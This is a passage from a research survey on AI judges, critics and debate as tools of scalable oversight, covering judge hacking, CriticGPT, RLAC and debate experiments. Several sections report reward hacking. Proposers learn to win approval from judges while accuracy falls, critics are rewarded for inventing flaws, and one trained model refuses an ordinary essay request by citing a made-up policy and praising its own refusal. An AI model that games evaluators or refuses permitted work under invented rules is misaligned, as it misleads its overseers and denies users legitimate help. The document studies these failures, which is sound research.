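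Independent judgment also prevented judge hacking when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposal, and in three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward did not make the proposer any better. A similar judge prevented judge hacking in all three of Zhou's runs with Gemma as the proposer. However, that judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary one only 256, so part of its advantage may have come from having more room to reason.

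A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can never select a correct answer that it failed to find. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's own answers were right 93% of the time and the proposer's 20%, so anyone who wanted correct answers could have used the judge's and ignored the proposer. This method is more useful for training a weaker or cheaper model than for choosing among proposals that the judge could not have produced. It also requires answers that the judge can compare with its own, which rules out most plans and research ideas.

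Weak judges don't benefit from committing to their own answer first. On the programming problems, doing so reduced the best-of-16 gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, most of whose own programs were wrong.

#### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the method with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best programs from each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged through DeepEval, a widely used evaluation framework. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

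One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With the framework's standard judge, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored well but failed the hidden tests. The typical program wrongly merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4. Opus 4.8 found the faulty line and cited it as a reason to give full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no program in either run both scored well and failed the hidden tests.

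On a second task, reading durations such as "2h30m" from text, committing first increased the number of bad programs with good scores from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge, Opus 4.8, had written a solution that accepted some malformed inputs and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the proposer converged on the same mistake, and its final programs also passed exactly two thirds of the checks, with an average score of 0.99.

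Before relying on a judge, Gozel recommends the quick check of having it solve the task a few times and testing its solutions. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task in all three attempts. When it served as an ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. The check flagged the duration task for Opus 4.8, but one success in three would also have cast doubt on the interval task, where committing to a solution first worked perfectly. Opus 4.8 may have been lucky with the solutions it committed to there.

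Gozel used only four small tasks, and on two of them the proposer wrote correct programs from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges, and so has an interest in finding that they need assessment. The experiment still shows that a recent frontier model can fail as a judge under a mild search, without any training. Developers have been slow to adopt the remedy. Gozel examined 24 standard judge configurations from eight evaluation frameworks, and none made the judge commit to an answer before seeing the proposal. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the proposal already in view, much like the instruction under which Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

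### Stronger judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the expectation that a better judge is harder to fool. The experiment paired two small proposers, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from several families. In each of the 12 pairings, Wang trained the proposer on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and kept the judge fixed. The judge answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning, and its confidence in "yes" was the reward.

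No pairing gained more than 4 points of accuracy on held-out problems, about what chance could produce, but approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy fell badly with the weakest judges. Under a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller proposer dropped from 33% correct to 2%, and by then the judge approved nearly everything. Approval exceeded accuracy by about 98 points, more than the 67 points that the proposer's initial accuracy would have allowed. Zhou's ceiling on this gap must therefore use current accuracy, which nobody knows without an answer key.

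Wang also ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The larger proposer gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge's reward was the problem for that model. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero. It may not have been able to learn much from such short training under any reward, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges.

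Results looked better on the answers sampled during training, whose accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four of these 11 that Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the proposer's random samples had become concentrated on the answers it was already most likely to give. Its best answer to a new problem was hardly better than before. A developer could easily mistake the rise in training accuracy for learning.

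The mistakes that fooled the judges were ordinary. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solution gets each number right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it.

#### What the 12 pairings can and cannot settle

Wang measured each judge's initial skill by how often it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and the depth of judge hacking by the rise in its false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise. Judges with more initial skill were hacked less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). With the smaller proposer, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and from 45% to 99% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

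Larger judges did better within each family, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth of judge hacking was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Even the best judge in the study ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers.

The data cannot show whether the judge's own skill or its lead over the proposer matters. Wang measures that lead by subtracting the proposer's skill from the judge's, and with only two proposers, the two explanations make very similar predictions. One comparison favours the judge's own skill. The smaller proposer fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge about three times sooner than the larger proposer fooled a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the smaller judge had the bigger lead. But the pairings share judges and proposers, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent observations, and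 most pairings had only two to four runs.

The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the proposer, the case that matters most for supervising very capable models. Only one judge was smaller than its proposer, and Wang doesn't treat it as a clean test because it solved the problems about as well and came from another model family. All the models are tiny by current standards. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the figures and reading the sampled answers.

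Wang showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, while those that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges had partial success. Judges therefore do not share all their weaknesses, and a different judge can catch some of the errors that another misses. But answers that fool a stronger judge seem more likely to fool others too.

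### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges answered in a single word, and a judge that reasons first might do better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of judge on general requests such as essays and advice, which have no answer key. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on its scores and used these as judges to train three proposers of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge then scored the results.

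When judges gave a score without reasoning, the proposers trained against them reached nearly the highest possible score from those judges, while their gold scores first rose and then fell. This is the same pattern of overoptimisation seen in best-of-n. It occurred with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and a larger judge only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

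When Liu and colleagues read what the proposers had written, they found that reasoning had not solved the problem, although the scores suggested it had. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama-3.1-8B replied that platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then marked the response as finished, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected over 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. In its reasoning about the essay, the gold judge repeated the invented policy as if it were real, and it gave the response the top score of 9.

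The strategy also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two responses, this model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it scored only 39%. A second version, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86% on the harder prompts. Neither of the other two proposers did as well on the benchmark, so not every model finds such a strategy. Warning the gold judge didn't help. Its instructions already included rules against manipulative outputs from earlier trials, and the researchers' attempts to target this strategy more directly also failed.

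The reasoning judges probably did well on gold scores because they had learned to copy the gold judge closely, including its weaknesses. In the successful runs, the smaller judges had trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the reasoning, gold scores did not keep rising. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers almost as well as before (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale up to 100). Judges trained on shorter reasoning also did worse, and at 1.7 billion parameters gold scores eventually fell even with a reasoning judge. The study therefore shows that reasoning judges can imitate a stronger judge while a model is being trained against them, and that the stronger judge was itself easy to fool, but it cannot show whether reasoning would help if the gold scores reflected real quality.

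It also casts doubt on experiments that use a large model in place of ground truth. Liu and colleagues had to read the answers to detect judge hacking because their only check was another judge, whereas Zhou had a hidden answer key and could detect it without reading any.

### Adding a few known answers

Of the remedies Rentschler and Roberts tested, a small amount of ground truth best prevented the late collapse. For a fraction of the training questions, they showed the judge the correct answer before asking whether the proposer's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable through long training when they did this for 10% of questions, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

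It is surprising that 1% was enough, since empty assurances would still have earned a high reward on the other 99%. It may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". If a trick raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward increases by about 0.1. If the judge knows the right answer and gives a wrong one a probability of 0.001, the proposer loses nearly 7 compared with an answer at 0.90. A few such penalties can outweigh many small gains. A pass-or-fail reward would lack this asymmetry and might need many more known answers.

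Experts could supply correct answers for 1% of questions in many fields where labelling every question would be too expensive. But the test used one small model on GSM8K, where each correct answer is a single number that the judge can immediately compare with the proposer's answer.

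## Critics trained to find errors

A critic names a specific flaw in a proposal, which people can often check more easily than they can assess the whole proposal. A judge that returns only a score gives them little to check. The simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate critiques written by people. Developers can also reward critiques that people rate highly, or criticisms that an outside check confirms. The choice of training method matters because a critique can be convincing but wrong.

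### Imitating human critiques

OpenAI researchers first trained critics to imitate human critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise model-written summaries. They then fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on both the summaries and the critiques, so the same model served as proposer and critic. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

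To test the critiques, the researchers asked people to list the flaws in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. People with help found about 50% more flaws. To check whether people were just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers included some summaries with a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they worked alone, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Most of them concerned minor flaws, typically something the summary left out.

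Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticise. People could find no flaws in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers. Larger models still did better when each model criticised its own answers, so the critiques improved faster than the answers became harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always hold. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding numbers and sorting words, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning of both answers and critiques. Zhou's self-play experiment gives some reason for doubt, since training made the proposer's wrong answers more convincing without making the model larger.

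The models were also better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at saying what the flaw was, so they seemed to recognise more flaws than they could explain. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Because the training examples contained critiques only of flawed answers, the models always produced a critique when asked, even if the answer was perfect. A separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticise.

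### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning from human ratings. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that quoted parts of an answer and commented on what was wrong with them. They trained it mostly on Python code written by ChatGPT:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into the code and describes it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
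2. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each one caught the bug, whether it invented problems or made trivial complaints, and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to score well on the reward model.

CriticGPT's reward was a prediction of human approval, which is a proxy for the quality of a critique. Inserting bugs into the code makes this proxy more reliable because the contractor knows of at least one real flaw and can check whether a critique found it. Contractors agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

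McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, meaning errors that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already spotted. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and in over 80% on inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. The researchers think the humans caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't always know the software libraries involved.

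Since a person had already found every natural bug, this test reveals little about errors that people miss. The researchers therefore ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second contractors found such a problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference reflects both CriticGPT's ability to pick out flawed answers and its power to persuade the reviewer, and only the first is useful. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer either did not believe the reported problem or did not consider it serious.

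#### Bugs caught and bugs made up

CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. For example, suppose a program has one bug, and each comment independently has a 20% chance of identifying it and a 10% chance of inventing one. A critique with five comments then has a 67% chance of catching the real bug and a 41% chance of containing at least one invented bug.

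The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. For each answer, they searched over 28 samples and kept the critique with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus gave more complete critiques but also more invented problems. They did not know which setting was best for training a proposer, because testing each one would have required a separate training run. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and left fewer invented ones, mostly by deleting comments.

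McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained proposers, but did not test this. They warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings, which might make training worse. The code in their tests was also short, while serious bugs in real software can be spread across many files.

### Why a critic may invent flaws

Suppose a critic earns 1 point whenever it persuades the judge to reject a proposal and nothing otherwise. If the proposal is correct, the critic earns nothing by honestly reporting no flaws, but it earns a point if it invents a flaw and the judge believes it. Training will therefore make convincing invented flaws more common.

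A penalty for invented flaws helps only up to a point. Suppose the critic gains 1 point if the judge accepts a flaw, loses c points if the judge dismisses it, and gets nothing for reporting no flaw. If the judge accepts a claim with probability q, reporting it pays on average when

q − c(1 − q) > 0, or q > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, inventing a flaw raises the critic's expected reward if the judge believes it more than half the time, and with c = 4, more than 80% of the time. Training can raise this probability, q, by making the invented flaws more convincing. A larger penalty would also discourage the critic from reporting real flaws that are hard to explain. With c = 4, the critic expects a higher reward for staying silent about a real flaw if the judge would believe it only 70% of the time. The underlying problem is that the reward depends on what the judge believes, and the judge needed a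 critic because it couldn't reliably find the flaws itself.

#### False alarms and missed flaws

When proposals are cheap, false alarms mainly cost money, while missed flaws lead the system to choose wrong answers. In the earlier example, a judge with a helpful critic accepted 18 correct and 8 wrong proposals out of 100, so 69% of those it accepted were correct. Suppose the critic also raises false alarms that make the judge reject half of these 26, whether or not they are correct. The judge now accepts 9 correct and 4 wrong proposals, so the share of correct ones is still 69%, but the system has to draw about 7.7 proposals on average to get one accepted, instead of 3.8. Missed flaws lower the share of accepted proposals that are correct, and drawing more proposals can't fix that.

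False alarms do more damage if they fall mainly on correct proposals. If they halve the number of correct proposals accepted but don't change the number of wrong ones, the judge accepts 9 correct and 8 wrong, and the share of accepted proposals that are correct drops to 53%. This might happen if a correct but unusual method attracts more objections than a familiar mistake. False alarms are also harmful when there are only a few proposals, because rejecting the one correct proposal leaves only wrong ones. During training, false alarms penalise correct answers, so the proposer may learn to avoid saying anything that attracts objections.

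### RLAC: checking each criticism

A critic no longer gains from persuading the judge if something else can check its criticisms. Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC) is built on this idea. It first appeared in a November 2025 preprint, *RLAC* (2025), and Wu, Zhang and colleagues published an extended version, *RLAC* (2026), at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

A long answer is fully correct only if it passes every relevant check, so one failed check is enough to show that it is wrong. In symbols, let R(c) be 1 if the answer passes check c and 0 if it fails. The product of R(c) over all checks equals the smallest R(c). A critic that could always find a failing check, if there was one, would make the other checks unnecessary. RLAC therefore trains the proposer to raise R and the critic to choose checks that lower it:

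1. The proposer writes several outputs for the same task, either ten biographies of a person or eight programs.
2. The critic reads an output and names one likely error. For a biography, it gives the number of a sentence and the wrong claim in at most eight words. For a program, it gives a test input on which the program should fail.
3. An outside validator checks the criticism. For a biography, it confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence and then compares the claim with Wikipedia. For a program, it runs the test input through the program and a reference solution, and compares the outputs.
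4. If the validator confirms the error, the critic gets 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the proposer gets 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train with direct preference optimisation, the method Zhou used for self-play. The proposer learns from pairs of passing and failing outputs, and the critic from pairs of confirmed and rejected criticisms.

The critic has to name an error every time, so it invents one whenever the output is correct. This does no harm if the validator works, because the validator rejects the invented error and the proposer keeps its reward. Missed errors are still a problem. If a biography contains five errors and the critic points to a correct sentence, the proposer gets the full reward.

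#### Results on biographies and code

For the biography task, Wu and colleagues used 120 people as subjects for training and another 50 for testing. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every biography, and with training against a fixed reward model, ArmoRM. The table shows the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies and the number of checks each method used to train the larger model.

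| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Checks (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 67.7% | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 77.5% | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 81.7% | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC's clearest advantage is that it needs far fewer checks. Its lead in accuracy is smaller and less certain. In three repeat runs with the smaller model, it averaged 83.1%, against 79.3% for checking every fact, with standard deviations of about 1.6 points. On articles about medical conditions, the figures were 95.5% and 94.5%. The tests also used FactScore, the fact-checking system that was the validator in training, so the results would not show whether the proposers had learned to exploit its mistakes.

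The code experiments avoid this weakness because they used public benchmarks that have their own tests. RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for reinforcement learning on the training problems' existing tests and 55.3 for a reward model. The base version of the same model started at 50.8 and scored 53.2 with RLAC, 52.3 with the existing tests and 49.1 with the reward model. The gains are modest, but RLAC used 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 training problems and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

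#### How much the trained critic adds

To test whether the critic needs training, the researchers repeated the biography experiment on Qwen3-4B with a frozen critic. The share of correct facts was slightly higher than with a trained critic (82.5% versus 81.7%), but the proposer achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, against 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

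By the end, only about 19% of the claims that the frozen critic named as errors were actually wrong. On the test biographies, 17.5% of the proposer's facts were wrong, so picking a claim at random would probably have worked about as well. The trained critic still found a real error about 40% of the time. However, even random picks give the proposer a useful reward, because a biography with fewer errors is more likely to pass. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from the validator, and the trained critic may mainly keep the proposer from cutting correct facts too.

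On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The resulting proposers scored 92.1% and 93.3% respectively on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, a difference of only two problems.

#### When there is no validator

The validator matters more than the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, training lowered the share of correct facts from 61.9% to 60.7%. RLAC can tolerate some errors, though. In the code experiments, a language model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the training problems' existing tests. Solutions from GPT-4o worked almost as well as those from a Qwen model (an average of 56.5 against 56.6). But these experiments had nearly correct programs and a set of tests available before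 training began.

A research plan has no reference solution or encyclopedia entry to check it against, so another model would have to act as the validator, and the critic could then gain by persuading that model. Judging one narrow claim may be easier than judging a whole plan, but the experiments don't test this. The biography critic also can't object that something important is missing, because it can only name errors in what the proposer wrote. The researchers expect RLAC to work for stories and scientific writing, but they didn't test it on either.

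### Locating known errors in expert-level work

A critic is useful only if it can find flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for measuring this ability, made up of long solutions in which experts identified the errors. The medical errors are mistakes that GPT-4 made on exam questions. For the science questions, specialists, most with PhDs, reviewed flawed solutions drafted by GPT-4 and rewrote most of the solutions to make the errors harder for a non-expert to notice. The fifth dataset covers law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar.

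In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, from Llama 3.3 70B to o3 and Claude Opus 4. Each model had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. A Claude Sonnet model then judged whether it matched the error the expert had described. The table shows how often the best model named the right error in flawed work. For law, Lojban and surgery, the figures refer to single sentences.

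| Subject | Reliable samples | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 222 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 382 | 69% | 79% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Mathematics and science theorems | 190 | 87% | 91% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about programs | 1,266 | 77% | 60% (human expert) |
| Law | 40 | 82% | 59% (human expert) |
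| Lojban | 120 | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Surgery | 212 | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |

The science result is better than it looks. Even when the correct solution was provided, o3 and the experts agreed on the first error only 79% of the time, so some of the disagreement is probably about where an error begins. The medical comparison overstates the models' ability. The questions were so hard that each clinician agreed with the official answer only 51–59% of the time, and they came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training.

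The models differed more in naming errors than in detecting that something was wrong. On the science questions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was clearly worse at naming the error. Saunders and colleagues had found the same gap in much weaker models. Rankings also changed with the subject. Overall, o3 was the best model. It led in medicine, science and code, and was the only one to match the expert in Lojban. In law, the Claude models named errors well while o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly, though that dataset is small. A critic's performance in one field is therefore weak evidence of its performance in another.

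Critics have improved quickly at finding bugs in short programs. One test mixed correct programs with programs whose bugs a 2023 version of GPT-4 had missed. The best model scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs accepted. On the science questions, the best model reached only 0.80. Accepting everything would have scored 0.67 on either test. The strongest models in the study date from spring 2025, so current ones probably do better. But the errors were fixed in advance, so no proposer could adapt to the critics. The scores for naming errors also cover only flawed work, so they do not measure how often a model wrongly reports flaws in correct solutions.

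The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time and a human expert 26%, which suggests that some of the recorded faults are debatable. Recchia and colleagues conclude that models find errors more easily when the final answer is wrong. If a critic can work out the correct answer, a wrong one shows that the argument contains a mistake. The critic lacks this clue when the answer is right, or when it cannot work out the answer, as with most research proposals.

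## One critique shown to a weaker judge

Even a critic that finds the flaw may not change the verdict, because the judge decides whether to accept the criticism. When proposers are stronger than their supervisors, the judge may know less than both the proposer and the critic. Researchers study debate to learn whether argument between strong models can help such a judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers and a judge pick one, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

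### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not see it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used experienced human debaters, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. They were right 74% of the time in the baseline, consultancy, where a single debater argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

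Much of this gain probably came from the quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, and one good quotation may settle the question. Debate helped less when judges could see the text. Someone judging a program or a proof can usually read all of it, so a critic can only point out flaws that the judge could in principle have found alone.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate with weaker language models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, judges were more accurate with debate than when asked directly. On mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. Debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

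Debate also beat consultancy on every task in that study, but consultancy was an easy baseline to beat. The experimenters told the consultant which answer to defend and chose a wrong one half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant had picked its own answer and been right 75% of the time, that judge would have scored 75%. The baseline also gets worse as models improve, because judges agree more often with stronger consultants, which Khan and colleagues found lowered the judges' accuracy. A real proposer normally defends the answer it rates best, so a fairer baseline is open consultancy, where the consultant chooses what to argue for. Kenton and colleagues found that wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in open consultancy too.

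### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) combined the fairer baseline with tasks where the judge can see everything. The proposer writes an answer, and the same model, in the role of critic, says whether it agrees and why. The two then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The critic is free to agree, and is told that it loses if it objects to an answer the judge finds correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

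The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In every pairing, the debater could solve more problems than the judge, by 8 to 13 percentage points on code and 32 to 50 on the puzzles.

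Because most of the proposers' answers were correct, Elasky and colleagues measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "wrong",

F1 = 2h / (2h + m + e)

where h is the number of answers that rightly got the label, m the number that should have got it but didn't, and e the number that got it in error. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. For example, if 74 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 74% accurate. Its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

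The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy, in points out of 100 with 95% intervals. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
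| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two, where a gain of more than 3 to 5 points is unlikely. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. With simpler instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 under consultancy but barely changed under debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points.

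#### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three successful pairings, the judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while false rejections changed by less than 3. The fall is larger as a share of wrong answers alone. About 26% of the larger Qwen proposer's answers were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 61% of these after consultancy and 33% after debate, and accepted about 95% of the correct answers in both cases.

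At those rates, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 81% to 89%. On harder problems, where only 20 of 100 proposals were correct, the same rates would raise the share more, from 28% to 42%, but most accepted answers would still be wrong. These experiments used fixed models and one answer per problem, so the rates could be worse when proposals are selected from a large pool or the proposer is trained against the judge.

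On the puzzles, Opus 4.5 often rejected correct grids when it judged from the answer alone, apparently because it couldn't work out the rule itself. Adding the proposer's explanation fixed most of these errors but also made the judge accept more wrong grids. Adding a critic then reduced the number of wrong grids accepted without bringing back the rejections of correct ones.

### When a critique helps

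Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic led the judge by roughly 12 to 20 points of macro-F1, on the paper's counts. It didn't help with the smaller Qwen critic, which led its judge by less than 1 point, or with the gpt-oss critic, which did worse than its judge. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, with solve rates of 60–74% and checking accuracies of 76–91%, so this didn't predict where debate would help.

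The pairings also differed in how often the judge did its own checking. In the successful pairings, the judge traced the code, tested the rule or did some other work of its own for 78–100% of its correct verdicts, whichever format it saw. The gpt-oss judge did such work for 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw the answer alone, but only 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. For the Qwen3-4B judge, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. These rates come from samples of the verdicts that a Claude Opus model read and labelled. The differences are too large for sampling error to explain, but no person has checked the labels.

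The evidence that the judge's checking matters is still weaker than the evidence that the critic's lead over the judge matters. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's, but a judge that copied the critic would have done as well. In the other two pairings, the critic had no lead, so more careful checking might not have helped much. Those judges checked less after seeing a critique but were no less accurate, perhaps because they were relying on a critic about as good as themselves. The five pairings cannot separate the effect of checking from that of the critic's lead, because every pairing had both or neither.

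If a judge does just as well by copying the critic's verdict as by checking the critique, a developer could drop the judge and use the verdict directly. A judge is useful because the critic may be unreliable, or may have learned in training to persuade. A judge that copies such a critic repeats all its mistakes, while one that checks the critique can reject some of them.

#### A critique that worked and one that didn't

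One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, so it reported success for some totals that no tree can have. It passed 4 of 10 hidden tests.

Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and a two-node case, ticked them off, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum, which the judge could check in a few lines of arithmetic. The judge derived it again, then made up a three-node test that neither debater had tried. The root's subtree has size 3 and each of the other two has size 1, so the total has to be 5. The program answered "Yes" to a smaller total, so the judge rejected it.

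In a debate between gpt-oss models, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge then appeared to check the input in a table, writing that the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1, though the program had no such case. The judge dismissed the criticism and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

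Critics sometimes objected to correct answers. On one tournament problem, a critic traced a correct program but forgot that a counter goes down after each step, so it found a mismatch that didn't exist. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the faulty trace. False objections made up 3–11% of critics' verdicts on code, but less than 2% on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a wrong trace looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program, whereas a made-up puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples. Missed flaws were more common than false objections in every pairing.

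#### Extra computation and extra speeches

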